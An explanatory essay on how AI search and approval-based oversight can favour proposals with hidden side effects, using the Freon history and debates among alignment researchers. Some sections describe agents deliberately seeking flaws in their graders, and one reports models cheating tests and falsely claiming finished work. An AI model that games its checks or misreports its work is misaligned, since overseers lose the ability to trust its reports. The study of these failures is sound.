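# Novel AI proposals with visible benefits and hidden side effects

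## What the overseer can and cannot check

An AI system that searches for plans, designs or chemical compounds usually considers a range of candidates and proposes the one that scores best on some criterion. An overseer, the person or group who judges the proposal (with or without help from other AI systems), approves or rejects it before anyone carries it out. The overseer can check only some of what matters. If the AI proposes a new battery, an engineer can measure in an afternoon how much charge it holds, but it is much harder to establish whether a solvent from the battery factory will collect in groundwater over twenty years.

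The visible merit of an option is the part of its value that the overseer can check before approving it, including any drawbacks the check reveals. Hidden harm is harm that the check misses. Leaving aside benefits that nobody foresaw, the true value of an option *a* is roughly V(a) = M(a) − H(a), where M is visible merit and H is hidden harm. The overseer's approval depends on M alone, so M serves as a proxy for the true value. An AI that proposes the candidate with the highest M does not take H into account. How much this matters may depend on search strength, which is the number of candidates the AI effectively considers before making its proposal. The overseer can approve a harmful option even when the AI has no bad intent and both parties are honest.

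### The approval-directed agent

*Approval directed agents*, an essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano on the explanatory website Arbital, describes the arrangement in a very pure form. An overseer named Hugh supervises an agent named Arthur. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh does not have to rate anything himself. In one version, Arthur predicts Hugh's answer on a scale from 0 to 1, supposing that Hugh understood the situation and had a few hours to think. The hypothetical Hugh can also have assistants, powerful computers and the benefit of hindsight, but Arthur still has to predict what Hugh would conclude with that help.

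Christiano contrasts this with a goal-directed agent, which pursues an outcome whether or not anyone can follow how it gets there. A goal-directed chess player makes the moves that win, while Arthur makes the moves that Hugh thinks are good. The quality of Arthur's decisions therefore cannot exceed the "minimum of Arthur's ability and Hugh's ability". In a later essay on Arbital, Christiano extends the point to a wider family of agents that act on their users' short-term preferences. These agents "only have as much foresight as the user". He regards this as their main drawback and, in a sense, the reason they are robust.

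The limit on what Hugh can evaluate affects harms as well as benefits. If he cannot follow a brilliant plan, he rates it poorly and it never happens. If he would not foresee a harm even after long thought, his rating does not reflect it, and an Arthur who predicts ratings perfectly will not take it into account either. Christiano accepts that Hugh might rate some actions highly because he does not understand them, and that an agent maximising Hugh's approval might find and take those actions. He hopes to avoid this by making Arthur's internal reasoning steps subject to approval too, but researchers disagree about how well overseers understand what a search finds.

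Adjusting the rating scale can penalise harms that the overseer has considered, but not harms that the overseer has not considered. In one of Christiano's examples, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes that Hugh, the overseer, knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, Arthur drives across, since crossing is very probably the best action. Christiano's remedy is for Hugh to rate a wrong crossing very badly and penalise excessive caution only slightly. This works because Hugh has thought about the bridge collapsing.

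### Midgley's refrigerant

People have long run searches of this kind without AI, and one from the late 1920s has nearly every feature of the problem. Refrigerators and air conditioners then ran on substances such as ammonia, chloromethane and sulfur dioxide. These worked well but were toxic or flammable, and Jacobsen notes in *Chlorofluorocarbons and Ozone Depletion* that exposure could injure or kill. General Motors owned the refrigerator maker Frigidaire, and its head of research, Charles Kettering, asked the engineer Thomas Midgley to find something better. Kettering (1947) recalled in *Biographical Memoir of Thomas Midgley, Jr* that they wanted a refrigerant that would not catch fire or harm the people exposed to it. It also needed suitable physical properties, above all a boiling point in the right range.

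Midgley and the chemist Albert Henne began with the periodic table. According to Invention & Technology's *Freon* (2010), they noticed that the known refrigerants all came from a small group of elements, within which flammability fell from left to right and toxicity fell from bottom to top. Both trends pointed to fluorine. This surprised Midgley, because many fluorine compounds are poisonous. But the carbon-fluorine bond seemed unusually stable. They made a series of compounds and tested each for boiling point, flammability and toxicity. Dichlorodifluoromethane (CCl₂F₂), later sold as Freon, met every requirement.

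Invention & Technology dates the start of the work to the autumn of 1928, but according to EBSCO's *Midgley Introduces Dichlorodifluoromethane as a Refrigerant Gas*, Kettering issued the challenge in early 1930 and the chemists finished in three days. In both accounts, Midgley announced the result to the American Chemical Society in 1930, at a meeting EBSCO places in Atlanta in April.

The safety checks were serious. Animals breathed vapour from the first batch without harm, and Kettering reports that in the final phase of the test the researchers replaced all the nitrogen in the animals' air with Freon. The next batches killed the animals quickly. The cause was an impurity, which EBSCO traces to the antimony trifluoride used in the synthesis, and a simple washing step removed it. Du Pont, General Motors' partner in manufacturing the gas, later ran its own extensive toxicity tests and reached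 the same favourable result. The check could therefore find a real hazard of the kind it was designed for. It also nearly led the researchers to reject a compound that deserved to pass, and Kettering thought it fortunate that the clean batch happened to come first.

Midgley then demonstrated the result in public by filling his lungs with Freon vapour and breathing it out gently over a burning candle. The candle went out, so one breath showed that the gas was neither poisonous nor flammable. EBSCO dates this demonstration to a medal ceremony in 1937, but Kettering, who worked with Midgley for decades, says he did it when presenting the first account of the research, and Invention & Technology also places it at the 1930 meeting. Seventeen years after that meeting, Kettering still described Freon as "altogether without harmful effects on man or animals", which was correct for every effect that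 anyone had checked.

The harm lay some 25 kilometres up. Rowland (1995), in *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry*, explains that most gases released at ground level leave the lower atmosphere in one of a few ways: they absorb visible sunlight and break apart, they dissolve in rain, or they oxidise. The chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the family to which Freon belongs, do none of these things. They drift about for decades until they rise above most of the ozone layer, where short-wave ultraviolet light splits them and releases chlorine atoms. Two reactions follow:

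Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and repeats the process. Rowland estimates that each atom destroys about 100,000 ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet radiation that would otherwise reach the ground, so its loss causes more skin cancer, among other harms.

Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland published this prediction in *Nature* on 28 June 1974, forty-four years after Midgley announced his refrigerant and thirty after his death. By Jacobsen's account, world production of CFCs had by then reached nearly a million tons a year. Balloon samples taken in 1975 confirmed that CFCs reach the stratosphere and break up there at the expected heights, but the chemical industry maintained that the evidence on ozone was inconclusive. The most striking evidence came in 1985, when Joseph Farman and his colleagues at the British Antarctic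 Survey reported that October ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen from 300–320 Dobson units (the standard measure of ozone overhead) in the 1960s to below 200. Two years later, governments agreed to cut CFC production in the Montreal Protocol.

The searchers in this case were human, and they tried a handful of compounds where an AI might try millions, but the process was the same. They generated candidates, filtered them on the properties that the overseers could check, and put forward the best performer, whose visible benefits were real.

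Freon was safe in a kitchen because it reacted with almost nothing, and it reached the stratosphere intact for the same reason. Selecting for a gas that was neither flammable nor toxic also meant selecting for one that rain and oxygen would not remove from the air. A single disaster chosen in hindsight cannot show how often this happens, and Freon also had unplanned benefits, such as dispersing insect repellent during the Second World War.

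### Why a cost escapes notice

Sometimes nobody measures a side effect, because the instrument may not exist, the test may cost too much, or it may be no one's job. Midgley tested only what happened when animals inhaled Freon. The British scientist James Lovelock, who had invented an extremely sensitive detector for trace gases, was the first person to track CFCs in the open air. He found CCl₃F, a close relative of Freon, near his home in Ireland and then in every air sample from a voyage to Antarctica in 1971. Rowland says the total in the atmosphere was roughly as much as industry had ever made.

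A measurement is of little use if nobody asks what it implies. Lovelock was using CFCs as markers of industrial haze, and in 1973, as *The Discovery of Global Warming* recounts, he wrote that their presence posed "no conceivable hazard". The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* distinguishes this kind of ignorance from ordinary scientific uncertainty, and gives ozone holes as an example of the unpleasant surprises it produces. Scientists in Midgley's day could measure ozone with a spectrometer designed in the 1920s, the same design that later revealed the Antarctic loss, but they had no reason to connect refrigerators with the stratosphere. Even an overseer who had made the connection in 1930 would probably have got no answer, because Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone described the chain reaction by which chlorine destroys ozone only in 1973, while thinking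 about volcanoes and rocket exhaust.

Other side effects appear too late for the overseer to check. Rowland gives best estimates of 50 years for the atmospheric lifetime of CCl₃F and 102 years for Freon. Ozone over Halley Bay kept to its usual pattern through the 1960s and early 1970s, so even an overseer who knew to monitor it from the day the station opened would have seen nothing alarming for about two decades. The damage also grew with the amount of CFC released, and after the war aerosol cans released far more than sealed refrigerators did.

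These causes call for different remedies. Money and instruments can fix a gap in measurement, but they aren't enough when nobody has thought to ask the right question. The overseer then needs other people or AIs to help find it. If a harm takes decades to appear, the overseer has to predict it or keep the ability to reverse the decision.

### What "unfamiliar" can mean

Much of the disagreement about AI proposals concerns unfamiliar options, and people use "unfamiliar" in at least three senses. An option may be new to the overseer, it may be unlike the training data of the evaluating model (the AI system that predicts or supplies the rating, as Arthur does for Hugh), or it may be something nobody has ever tried.

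An option can be unfamiliar in one of these senses and ordinary in another. A treatment that is routine in one country may be new to a hospital committee in the next, and the committee can look up its side effects. A plan made of common steps may closely resemble a model's training data even though nobody has combined those steps before. Freon was not wholly new either. According to EBSCO, the Belgian chemist Frédéric Swarts had done basic research on such compounds decades earlier, which led to no application. But releasing them by the hundred thousand tons was new. Midgley's trends in the periodic table worked somewhat like an evaluating model. They summarised the known refrigerants and extrapolated well on flammability and toxicity, but they contained no information about how long a gas stays in the air.

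Distinguishing between kinds of unfamiliarity matters because a safeguard that detects one kind may miss another. An option has no record of consequences to consult only when nobody has tried it.

### Deception and faked benefits

Midgley had given a similar demonstration in October 1924 for leaded petrol, his other famous invention, but unlike in the 1930 candle demonstration, he knew about the danger. Lead was a well-known poison, and workers making the additive had already fallen ill and died. Edelmann (2016) recounts in *The Life and Legacy of Thomas Midgley Jr* that Midgley poured tetraethyl lead over his hands in front of journalists, inhaled the vapour for a minute, and declared that he could do this every day without harm. Edelmann concludes that he consciously lied.

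Making a proposer honest would address the first case but not the second. In a case between the two, an AI could foresee a harm but doesn't mention it, because nobody asked and the rating doesn't depend on it. The harm still counts as a hidden side effect, since the definition depends on what the overseer's check detects, regardless of what the AI knows.

A faked benefit differs from a hidden side effect because better testing of the promised benefit exposes it. For example, a refrigerant might pass its fire test only because the sample contained an additive that the product lacked. Freon's benefits were real, so more fire tests would only have strengthened the case for approving it.

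### Five positions

People who accept that hidden costs exist still disagree about how serious they are and what to do about them:

1. Stronger search makes matters worse, because the more candidates an AI considers, the more likely it is that the winner owes its high score to something the overseer's check leaves out.
2. A well-assisted overseer can find the costs before approving anything, since AI critics, debaters and explanations can improve along with the systems that make the proposals.
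3. Nobody needs to list the possible harms in advance if the AI pays a penalty for how much its actions change the world, compared with a baseline such as doing nothing.
4. An AI should hold back from unfamiliar actions and stay close to those with a track record, even though this means giving up some good ideas.
5. No check made beforehand will catch everything, so the sensible course is to try options on a small scale, watch what happens, and correct mistakes before they spread.

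## The case that stronger search finds worse hidden costs

An AI that tests ten thousand battery designs will probably find one that scores better than the best of a hundred. According to the first position, the winning design will also tend to have worse hidden side effects, because a design ranks first partly through whatever the overseer's check leaves out. How far this holds depends on how visible merit and hidden side effects vary together across the candidates.

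### Choosing the best of n

In this model, as before, each candidate is a random draw with true value V = M − H, where M is its visible merit and H is its hidden cost. Both are measured relative to the average candidate, so they average zero, and in units that give M a standard deviation of 1. H has standard deviation s, and its correlation with M is r. If r is positive, candidates that look better also tend to do more hidden harm. If M and H follow a joint normal distribution, a candidate with visible merit m has an expected hidden cost of rsm, so its expected true value is m(1 − rs).

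The best of 100 candidates has an expected visible merit of about 2.51, and the best of 10,000 about 3.85. If hidden costs vary twice as much as merits (s = 2), the winner turns out like this:

| Correlation r | Hidden cost, n = 100 | Net value, n = 100 | Hidden cost, n = 10,000 | Net value, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.51 | 0 | 3.85 |
| 0.3 | 1.51 | 1.00 | 2.31 | 1.54 |
| 0.6 | 3.01 | −0.50 | 4.62 | −0.77 |

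When r = 0, search alone does no harm, because the winner has the hidden cost of an average candidate however many candidates the AI considers. This holds even if the average candidate is dangerous. If the average candidate is 3 units worse than doing nothing, the best of 100 is 0.49 units worse than doing nothing, and the best of 10,000 is 0.85 units better. So the belief that new options are risky isn't enough reason to avoid searching harder for them.

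With r = 0.3, the winner's hidden cost rises from 1.51 to 2.31 as the search widens. But visible merit rises faster, so the overseer still gains from the wider search, although much less than the score suggests. The last row is the only one where the overseer would do better to pick a candidate at random, and there a search a hundred times wider makes the loss larger.

The change comes when rs exceeds 1, that is, when each extra unit of visible merit brings more than one unit of hidden cost. This can't happen if hidden costs vary less than visible merits, however strong the correlation between them.

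The strong form of the position therefore requires a reason to expect a large positive r. Ordinary error makes r positive, but not large enough. Suppose a candidate's score is its true value plus an independent mistake in the check. High scorers will then tend to be candidates that the check overrates, which decision theorists call the optimizer's curse. Here the mistake is H, and r equals s. Because the mistake accounts for only part of the variation in scores, s is below 1, and so is rs. The chosen candidate tends to be worse than its score, but the overseer still gains on average from more search. A worse result requires a case like Freon, in which one property (chemical inertness) produced both the merit and the harm.

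The picture is less reassuring with heavy tails, where extreme values turn up more often than a bell curve allows. Suppose one candidate in a thousand hits a fault in the check that adds ten units to its score. A search of 100 candidates has about a 10% chance of including one. A search of 10,000 will almost certainly include several, and one of them will win because no ordinary candidate scores close to ten. The search is then choosing among only the ten or so candidates that hit the fault, so it selects for real quality about as well as a search of ten candidates would.

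More generally, if errors have heavier tails than true values, a wide enough search returns a winner whose score is almost all error, and its expected true value falls back towards the average. If true values have the heavier tails, the winner is probably a real breakthrough. When r = 0, search doesn't make the winner's hidden cost worse on average, but heavy tails still matter because that average may combine many harmless cases with a rare disaster. An overseer who approves thousands of proposals is likely to approve a disastrous one eventually.

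### Why the missing attributes fall

Competition for limited resources is a general reason to expect merit and hidden cost to rise together. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this competition. A human cares about L attributes of the world and prefers more of each. Because resources are limited, a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the function C increases with every attribute. Once C(s) reaches 0, increasing one attribute requires decreasing another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The human gives a robot a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes, with J < L, and the robot keeps increasing the proxy for as long as it can.

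The first theorem is that if this process settles, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its floor. Suppose the robot has stopped while one of these attributes is still above its floor. It could lower that attribute slightly and spend the freed resources on one the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the robot had not finished. The robot doesn't have to dislike the omitted attribute for this to happen, because lowering it frees resources that can raise the proxy.

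An attribute at its floor need not be a disaster, since gains in other attributes might outweigh the loss. The main theorem gives the condition under which they don't. For every utility level u, the set of states that are both possible and worth at least u to the human must be compact, which loosely means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. If this condition holds, then for any level of utility, however low, full optimisation of any proxy that leaves out even one attribute will eventually push the human to that level or below, provided that an omitted attribute has a low enough floor. The condition is also necessary, because where compactness fails, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can construct a proxy that the robot optimises fully without this guaranteed loss.

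Diminishing returns are the usual way to meet the condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as the extra utility it brings per unit of resource spent on it. If sensitivity falls towards zero as an attribute grows (and some technical conditions hold), the robot ends up causing increasingly harmful losses in the attributes the proxy omits for nearly worthless gains in the attributes it includes.

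They illustrate this with a content recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder and more costly, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. When optimisation starts from a ranking with high diversity and well-being, total utility rises at first, levels off, and then drops below where it began. The same happens with any other pair of attributes. If no attribute can go below zero, the best possible state has all four at 5, for a total of 20. Maximising the sum of the first two takes each to about 7.07 and the others to zero, for a total of 14.1.

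That arithmetic also shows that the theorem depends on how bad an attribute can get. If attributes can't fall below zero, the system ends up worse than it should be but not ruined. Unlimited loss requires an attribute that can get worse without limit, or at least very bad by the human's standards. The theorem also concerns the end of the process, so it doesn't give the point at which improvement turns into damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that early steps can reliably help if the proxy covers the attributes with the highest sensitivity and the robot wastes nothing.

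Their strongest assumption is that a single budget connects everything the human values. Some factory harms do work that way. If careful disposal of a solvent costs money that could buy better electrodes, an AI scored on electrodes will spend less on disposal. Preventing other harms takes nothing away from the promised benefit, so the AI gains nothing by making them worse (the r = 0 row of the table). The same reasoning suggests a remedy. If an AI could hold every unmentioned attribute at its starting level, gains in a suitable proxy would become real gains.

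### Agents that aim at the rating

The search described so far generates candidates blindly, and some happen to fall into a gap in the check. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues that an agent whose goal is a high rating is more dangerous, because it has a reason to look for those gaps.

Turner considers designs in which an actor proposes plans and a grader rates them. Someone who wants diamonds might train an actor to want plans that the grader predicts will yield a great many diamonds. Turner objects that even if the training works perfectly, the actor wants high ratings rather than diamonds, and a plan that confuses the grader serves that goal as well as a plan that produces diamonds. The actor can confuse the grader without tampering with anything physical. The grader can even be hypothetical, such as a prediction of what a wise person would conclude after long thought, which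 is how Christiano's Arthur uses Hugh.

Turner illustrates the difference with a mother who wants her son to work hard and behave well. In one version, she makes him care about exactly those things. In the other, she makes him care about plans that she would evaluate as hard work and good behaviour. At first the two boys act alike. Then the second boy, who consults a mental model of his mother, begins spending time near the gym teacher, because her crush on the teacher slightly inflates her opinion of any plan that involves him. Much later, when the boy is far cleverer than she is, he finds that a meaningless pattern of scribbles on a blackboard would make his model of her return a rating of ten million, where good plans get an eight or a nine. He has no secret agenda in either case, since he is pursuing the goal she gave him.

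This is the optimizer's curse, except that the agent can find errors deliberately instead of by chance. In the selection model, most small searches don't encounter a fault that affects one candidate in a thousand, but an agent that understands the check can look for that fault directly. Turner accepts some uses of ratings. A person who thinks of five things to do with a brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is only using a rating to choose, and may make a small mistake. Turner also expects little trouble if an agent has only a few simple actions available. But if an action can be as complex as three paragraphs of English, he thinks a clever approval-directed agent will find seriously misleading ones. He is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader secure against an equally intelligent actor, and about 90% confident even if the grader is reasonably smarter. He advises giving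 up on such designs and building agents that care about the diamonds themselves.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments. He accepted that an AI which searches a large space of plans and carries out the top scorer will favour plans whose scores are too high. But he disagreed that people should therefore avoid building one, because Turner had not shown that the alternative escapes the same problem. Somebody has to instil the right values in the first boy, and a mother who gets this slightly wrong might raise a son who values doing challenging things and enrols in harder and harder courses while his grades collapse. In the diamond case, a trainer might reward the AI for a realistic picture of diamonds, and so produce an AI that pursues pictures instead of diamonds. Mistaken evaluations cause the failure in both designs, though in the alternative they happen during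 training rather than when the AI is choosing plans.

Shah also denied that considering only two or three plans makes an agent safe, because those plans aren't random and the process that produced them matters. He argued that a grader only needs to be good enough that this particular actor cannot exploit its errors, and that it can look at much more than the finished plan, including the reasoning behind the plan and the AI's whole training history. A good grader would reject a plan that made the AI much more intelligent without improving the grader to match.

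Turner answered that the two kinds of agent treat errors differently. An agent that values diamonds may stumble on a plan that fools its own judgement, but it doesn't want to, so it avoids the parts of the search where such plans are likely, whereas an agent that values ratings seeks them out. Shah doubted the contrast. He imagined a diamond-loving AI that finds a cheaper process which leaves some impurities, and must decide how impure a diamond can be. Its search for efficiency also presses on the weak points of its own concept of a diamond. Wei Dai, who also took part in the discussion, pointed out that humans hold values directly and still talk themselves into cults and disastrous ideologies.

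Turner and Shah did not settle which design is better, but they agree that search against a flawed check favours proposals that exploit its flaws, which is enough for the first position. Given Shah's reply, the practical question is whether the check can be good enough for the search it faces. Turner's probabilities are his own estimates, and neither he nor Shah offered an experiment on how quickly exploitable errors appear as the actor improves.

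### Training on approval

Training can also lead an AI to favour errors that reviewers miss, even if the AI never ranks a list of plans. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute make this argument about AI safety research. AI developers hope to hand much of this research to AI agents, and it would end in an assessment of whether the next, more capable system is safe to deploy. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this assessment could be convincing but badly wrong, even if the agents aren't sabotaging anything.

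Bowkis and colleagues focus on tasks with no clear standard of success, where human judgement goes wrong in systematic ways. One such task is deciding how much an honesty test on a small model reveals about a larger one. Developers train agents partly on human approval, which discourages the mistakes people notice, so the remaining mistakes end up "concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch". Bowkis and colleagues call this optimisation pressure and expect that it could make errors harder to spot over time.

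It matters whether hidden errors make up a larger share because there are more of them or only because there are fewer visible ones. Suppose an agent's reports contain 100 errors, and reviewers can catch 80 of them. Training removes 70 of the 80. Reviewers miss 20 of the 30 errors left, so the share they miss has risen from a fifth to two thirds. But the number they miss is still 20, and the reports are much more accurate. Hidden errors increase only if training for approval rewards something that produces them, such as describing weak results with great confidence. Bowkis and colleagues do list overselling incomplete work among the faults of current models. They are right to conclude only that AI research that has passed human review *could* contain more errors than comparable human research.

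Their other main concern is what they call alien mistakes. Reviewers learn where to look for errors by watching people make them, and an AI may make errors in other places. In their example, an agent writes a test for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of a hidden objective, and names the file scheming_test.py. The model under test can read the file name and infer the test's purpose. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a human reviewer might not think to check for it. The error is trivial to fix once someone notices it. Leaks can also be less obvious, since language models can sometimes recognise an author from subtle features of the text. Whether reviewers catch fewer unfamiliar flaws is an empirical question.

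*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* presents an argument and reports no experiment of its own. Its figures on current models come from the developers' documents. On coding tasks that are impossible to complete, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claims to have finished in 29% of samples. These errors were all detected, and Bowkis and colleagues say that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. The figures therefore show that training leaves serious faults in place, but not how many go undetected. One study they propose would come closer to measuring that, by having a red team prompt an agent to hide errors in a body of research papers and a blue team with AI help try to find them.

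### The air conditioner dispute

A market is also a search. Manufacturers offer many designs, buyers reward the ones they like, and a fault that buyers don't notice can survive. For this reason, a group of alignment researchers argued about portable air conditioners in 2022. In *Preregistration*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022) set out to test one such unnoticed fault in his own flat.

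Wentworth had complained about the top-rated new air conditioner on Amazon, which had a single hose. As *Preregistration* explains, a one-hose machine draws in air from the room and splits it into two streams. It pumps heat from one to the other, then blows the hot stream out of the window and the cool stream back into the room. This removes air from the room, so the pressure drops slightly and outside air, usually warm, seeps in through gaps elsewhere in the building. A two-hose machine avoids the problem by drawing the air for its hot stream from outdoors. Buyers feel the machine's cold air but don't blame it for the warm air seeping in elsewhere. He claimed that they would gladly pay for a second hose if they understood this, and that the world is full of serious problems that persist because hardly anyone notices them.

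Paul Christiano disagreed in a comment on Wentworth's post, estimating that using one hose reduces the machine's efficiency by about 25–30% when it cools a room from 90°F to 80°F. He reasoned that each unit of air blown outside carries away heat in proportion to the difference between exhaust and indoor temperature, while the air that replaces it brings back heat in proportion to the difference between outdoor and indoor temperature, so the fraction lost is (outside − inside) / (exhaust − inside). He also pointed to official efficiency ratings and to a review by The Wirecutter, a product-testing site, which found little difference between one hose and two. Wentworth found weaknesses in both. The official rating gives 80% of its weight to conditions in which outdoors is only 3°F warmer than indoors, where the leak hardly matters, and the reviewers had measured the temperature only within six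 feet of the machine.

Wentworth built a second hose out of cardboard for his own machine and published his prediction before running the test. He planned to let the temperature in a closed bedroom settle, then measure how much cooler the room was than the air outside. He was about 90% confident that two hoses would increase this gap by at least half, and his central guess was double. Christiano expected an increase of 33–43%. Wentworth admitted that he had picked a favourable example, so a success would be only weak evidence for his general view, while a failure would count against it.

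Both predictions failed. *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion*, which Wentworth posted that June, reports that with the fan on low, the temperature gap was 20.6°F (11.4°C) with one hose and 22.7°F (12.6°C) with two. With the fan on high, the gaps were 18.7°F (10.4°C) and 22.2°F (12.3°C). The second hose improved the gap by 10% on low and 19% on high.

A control run suggested why. With the machine off, the room was 13.1°F (7.3°C) cooler than outdoors, either because it warmed up very slowly or because cooler rooms next door kept its temperature down. Much of the measured gap therefore did not come from the air conditioner. Wentworth then compared the room's temperature on the high fan setting with that in the control run. By that measure, one hose cooled the room by 2.6°F (1.4°C) and two hoses by 5.1°F (2.8°C), close to the doubling he had guessed. He warned readers to be suspicious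 of this result because he had chosen the analysis after seeing the first one fail.

The estimated improvement depends heavily on the method. The control run took place in the evening, when it was cooler outside. Subtracting the control gap from the other gaps to account for this leaves 5.6°F and 9.1°F on the high setting, an improvement of about 60%. On the low setting, it leaves 7.5°F and 9.6°F, an improvement of only 28%. A single control run with one machine in one bedroom is not enough to tell which figure is right.

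Critics also disputed what any of the figures would prove. One commenter, who had designed consumer products, pointed out that the one-hose machine had cooled the room to about 66°F on a hot day, which is all that most buyers want. Wentworth priced the second hose at $20 or less, but the same commenter replied that a real product also involves packaging, redesign and competition with better two-hose models already on sale. Another commenter found that 3 of the 694 one- or two-hose models at a large Dutch retailer had two hoses. In a country where people need cooling for a few days a year, buyers may knowingly accept a cheap, inefficient machine, in which case its inefficiency isn't hidden from them.

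Even a clear win for Wentworth would not have been enough evidence for the first position. It would have shown that a search guided by buyers' ratings can keep a fault that buyers miss, but the test didn't compare a weak search with a strong one, so it could not show the fault getting worse as search improves. Wentworth had also chosen a fault that experts could see easily, and argued from it that experts must overlook subtler ones.

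Christiano said the discussion changed his estimate, but the experiment hardly did. Other commenters pointed out that he had overlooked how the machine's suction changes the normal flow of air into a house, which roughly halved the loss. He had also assumed too high an exhaust temperature, and the two mistakes happened to cancel. Accounting for humidity then raised his estimate of the loss to 35–40%, so a one-hose machine needs about 54–67% more energy for the same cooling. He expected his reasoning about AI to contain many similar oversights, even after hundreds of hours of thought. Although he had missed the point about airflow entirely, he needed very little specialist knowledge to follow it once somebody else raised it, and he connected this with his view that checking an answer is easier than producing one.

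## The case that a well-assisted overseer can find the costs

Christiano corrected his estimate as soon as another commenter mentioned the airflow. According to the second position, AI systems can help an overseer in the same way, by searching each proposal for flaws and pointing them out. The overseer would only have to confirm that a flaw was real.

### Knowing what the agent knows

Christiano calls the overseer's task informed oversight, which means being able to work out everything the agent knows about how good a proposed action is. One of his examples is an AI trained to make original art. If the overseer can't tell original work from plagiarism, copying may earn as high a rating as creating. Having the same data as the agent isn't enough, because an overseer can watch every bit that crosses a network and still not recognise an attack.

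Jessica Taylor stated the problem more formally in *Informed oversight* (2016, posted as jessicat). An overseer B has a utility function U. An agent A produces an output y and receives a reward B(y). If B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to A, meaning that A can't predict which way B's estimate will be wrong, then A does best by B's standards when it maximises its reward. An agent that knows B overrates a certain kind of plan can gain by proposing plans of that kind. Taylor notes that the difficulty can arise even if B is smarter than A. In the art example, A may know which painting it copied, and B may have no way to find out.

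Informed oversight therefore covers only harms the agent knows about. If an AI that knew only the chemistry of 1930 had proposed Freon, an overseer who knew everything the AI knew would still have approved it.

Wei Dai raised a related gap in a discussion with Evan Hubinger, a fellow alignment researcher. Training keeps whatever scores well, so it can settle on a line of thought that happens to trigger a flaw in the overseer's evaluation while the agent is thinking about something else. The overseer then can't learn about the flaw from the agent, because the agent doesn't know about it. Hubinger suggested that the overseer inspect how the agent developed during training, find the last version it could still oversee, and retrain from there. This assumes that training changes an agent gradually, and Dai wasn't sure that future methods would.

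### Approving only what the overseer can foresee

Dai had earlier proposed a simpler rule in the comments under Christiano's essay on reward engineering. If the overseer can't see why an action is good, it should give the action a low rating. The agent could attach an explanation to help the overseer understand. This would limit the agent to the overseer's level of ability, but Dai thought that was acceptable because the overseer could become more capable by using copies of the agent as assistants.

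Christiano replied that the rule could greatly reduce performance, because it would forbid any action that works well in practice but is very hard to explain. Better assistants might eventually explain such an action, but by then the agent would have found more sophisticated actions that the new overseer couldn't explain. He suspected that human intelligence depends heavily on regularities that work but are hard to explain.

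Dai asked why the overseer couldn't approve an action after seeing from the record that it works. Christiano answered that an overseer that accepts "well it worked, didn't it?" still has the original problem, because the agent may know that the action only looked good. He also doubted that anyone could cleanly apply the rule "approve only what you understand". Every action has many consequences that the overseer understands and many that it doesn't, so the rule, taken literally, would forbid every action.

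Explanations have weaknesses too. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, considers an agent that earns reward both for a well-rated action and for an informative explanation of it. These rewards conflict when a good explanation would lower the action's rating, as when the agent knows the action has a side effect. Christiano added that an agent can know things through complicated patterns in its training data that no short explanation would convey.

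Dai then asked whether any of this was specific to AI, since an overseer who made all the decisions itself would also sometimes choose actions with bad consequences it hadn't foreseen. Christiano thought the risk was smaller in that case, because people who devise a sophisticated plan usually understand why it works. He allowed that they might instead hit on a great action by luck or run a very powerful search, and said that "really powerful searches are scary for the same reason".

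Dai pointed out that people also rely on what has worked before. Someone with an imperfect detector of network attacks might try many defences, find one that stops the alarms only by blinding the detector, and use it everywhere. Midgley's case suggests that understanding why a plan works may not be enough either, since he understood why Freon didn't burn and still missed the harm. That understanding reveals a side effect only if someone continues the same reasoning beyond what is needed to explain the benefit.

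If the overseer can't tell good plans from bad ones that look good, the agent could at least avoid settling on one of them arbitrarily. *Informed oversight through an entropy-maximization objective* proposes rewarding the agent for spreading its choices over many highly rated plans. This works if bad plans are rare among those the overseer likes. But a commenter points out that they may be common, because a good plan has to get every step right, while a plan with one subtle bug can vary freely in its other steps. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each with only one sound version, and the overseer can check every step but the last. If the last step has a hundred versions, 99 of the 100 plans that pass are bad.

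### Whether checking is easier than producing

The second position depends on overseers being better at judging proposals than at producing them. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, defends this in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match without being able to play at that level, and buyers can compare smartphones they couldn't build. Solutions to many formal problems also take much less time to check than to find.

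Leike's most detailed evidence comes from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. A paper takes at least a few months of full-time work, say 1,000 hours, while four reviewers might spend three hours each. Yet when two committees judged the same papers, they agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept, though two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time, because they would both reject most of them. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees were right, since both can miss the same flaw. Leike also lists cases where the principle fails. For example, nutritional supplements often lack their advertised benefits, and buyers can't tell because testing them takes an expensive laboratory.

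John Wentworth, of the air conditioner dispute, objected with an example from computing. Anyone can write a program that halts, or eventually stops running, but no method can determine, for every possible program, whether it halts. Checking something can therefore be harder than producing it. Wentworth argued that people get the opposite intuition from problems in the class NP, whose solutions are by definition easy to check.

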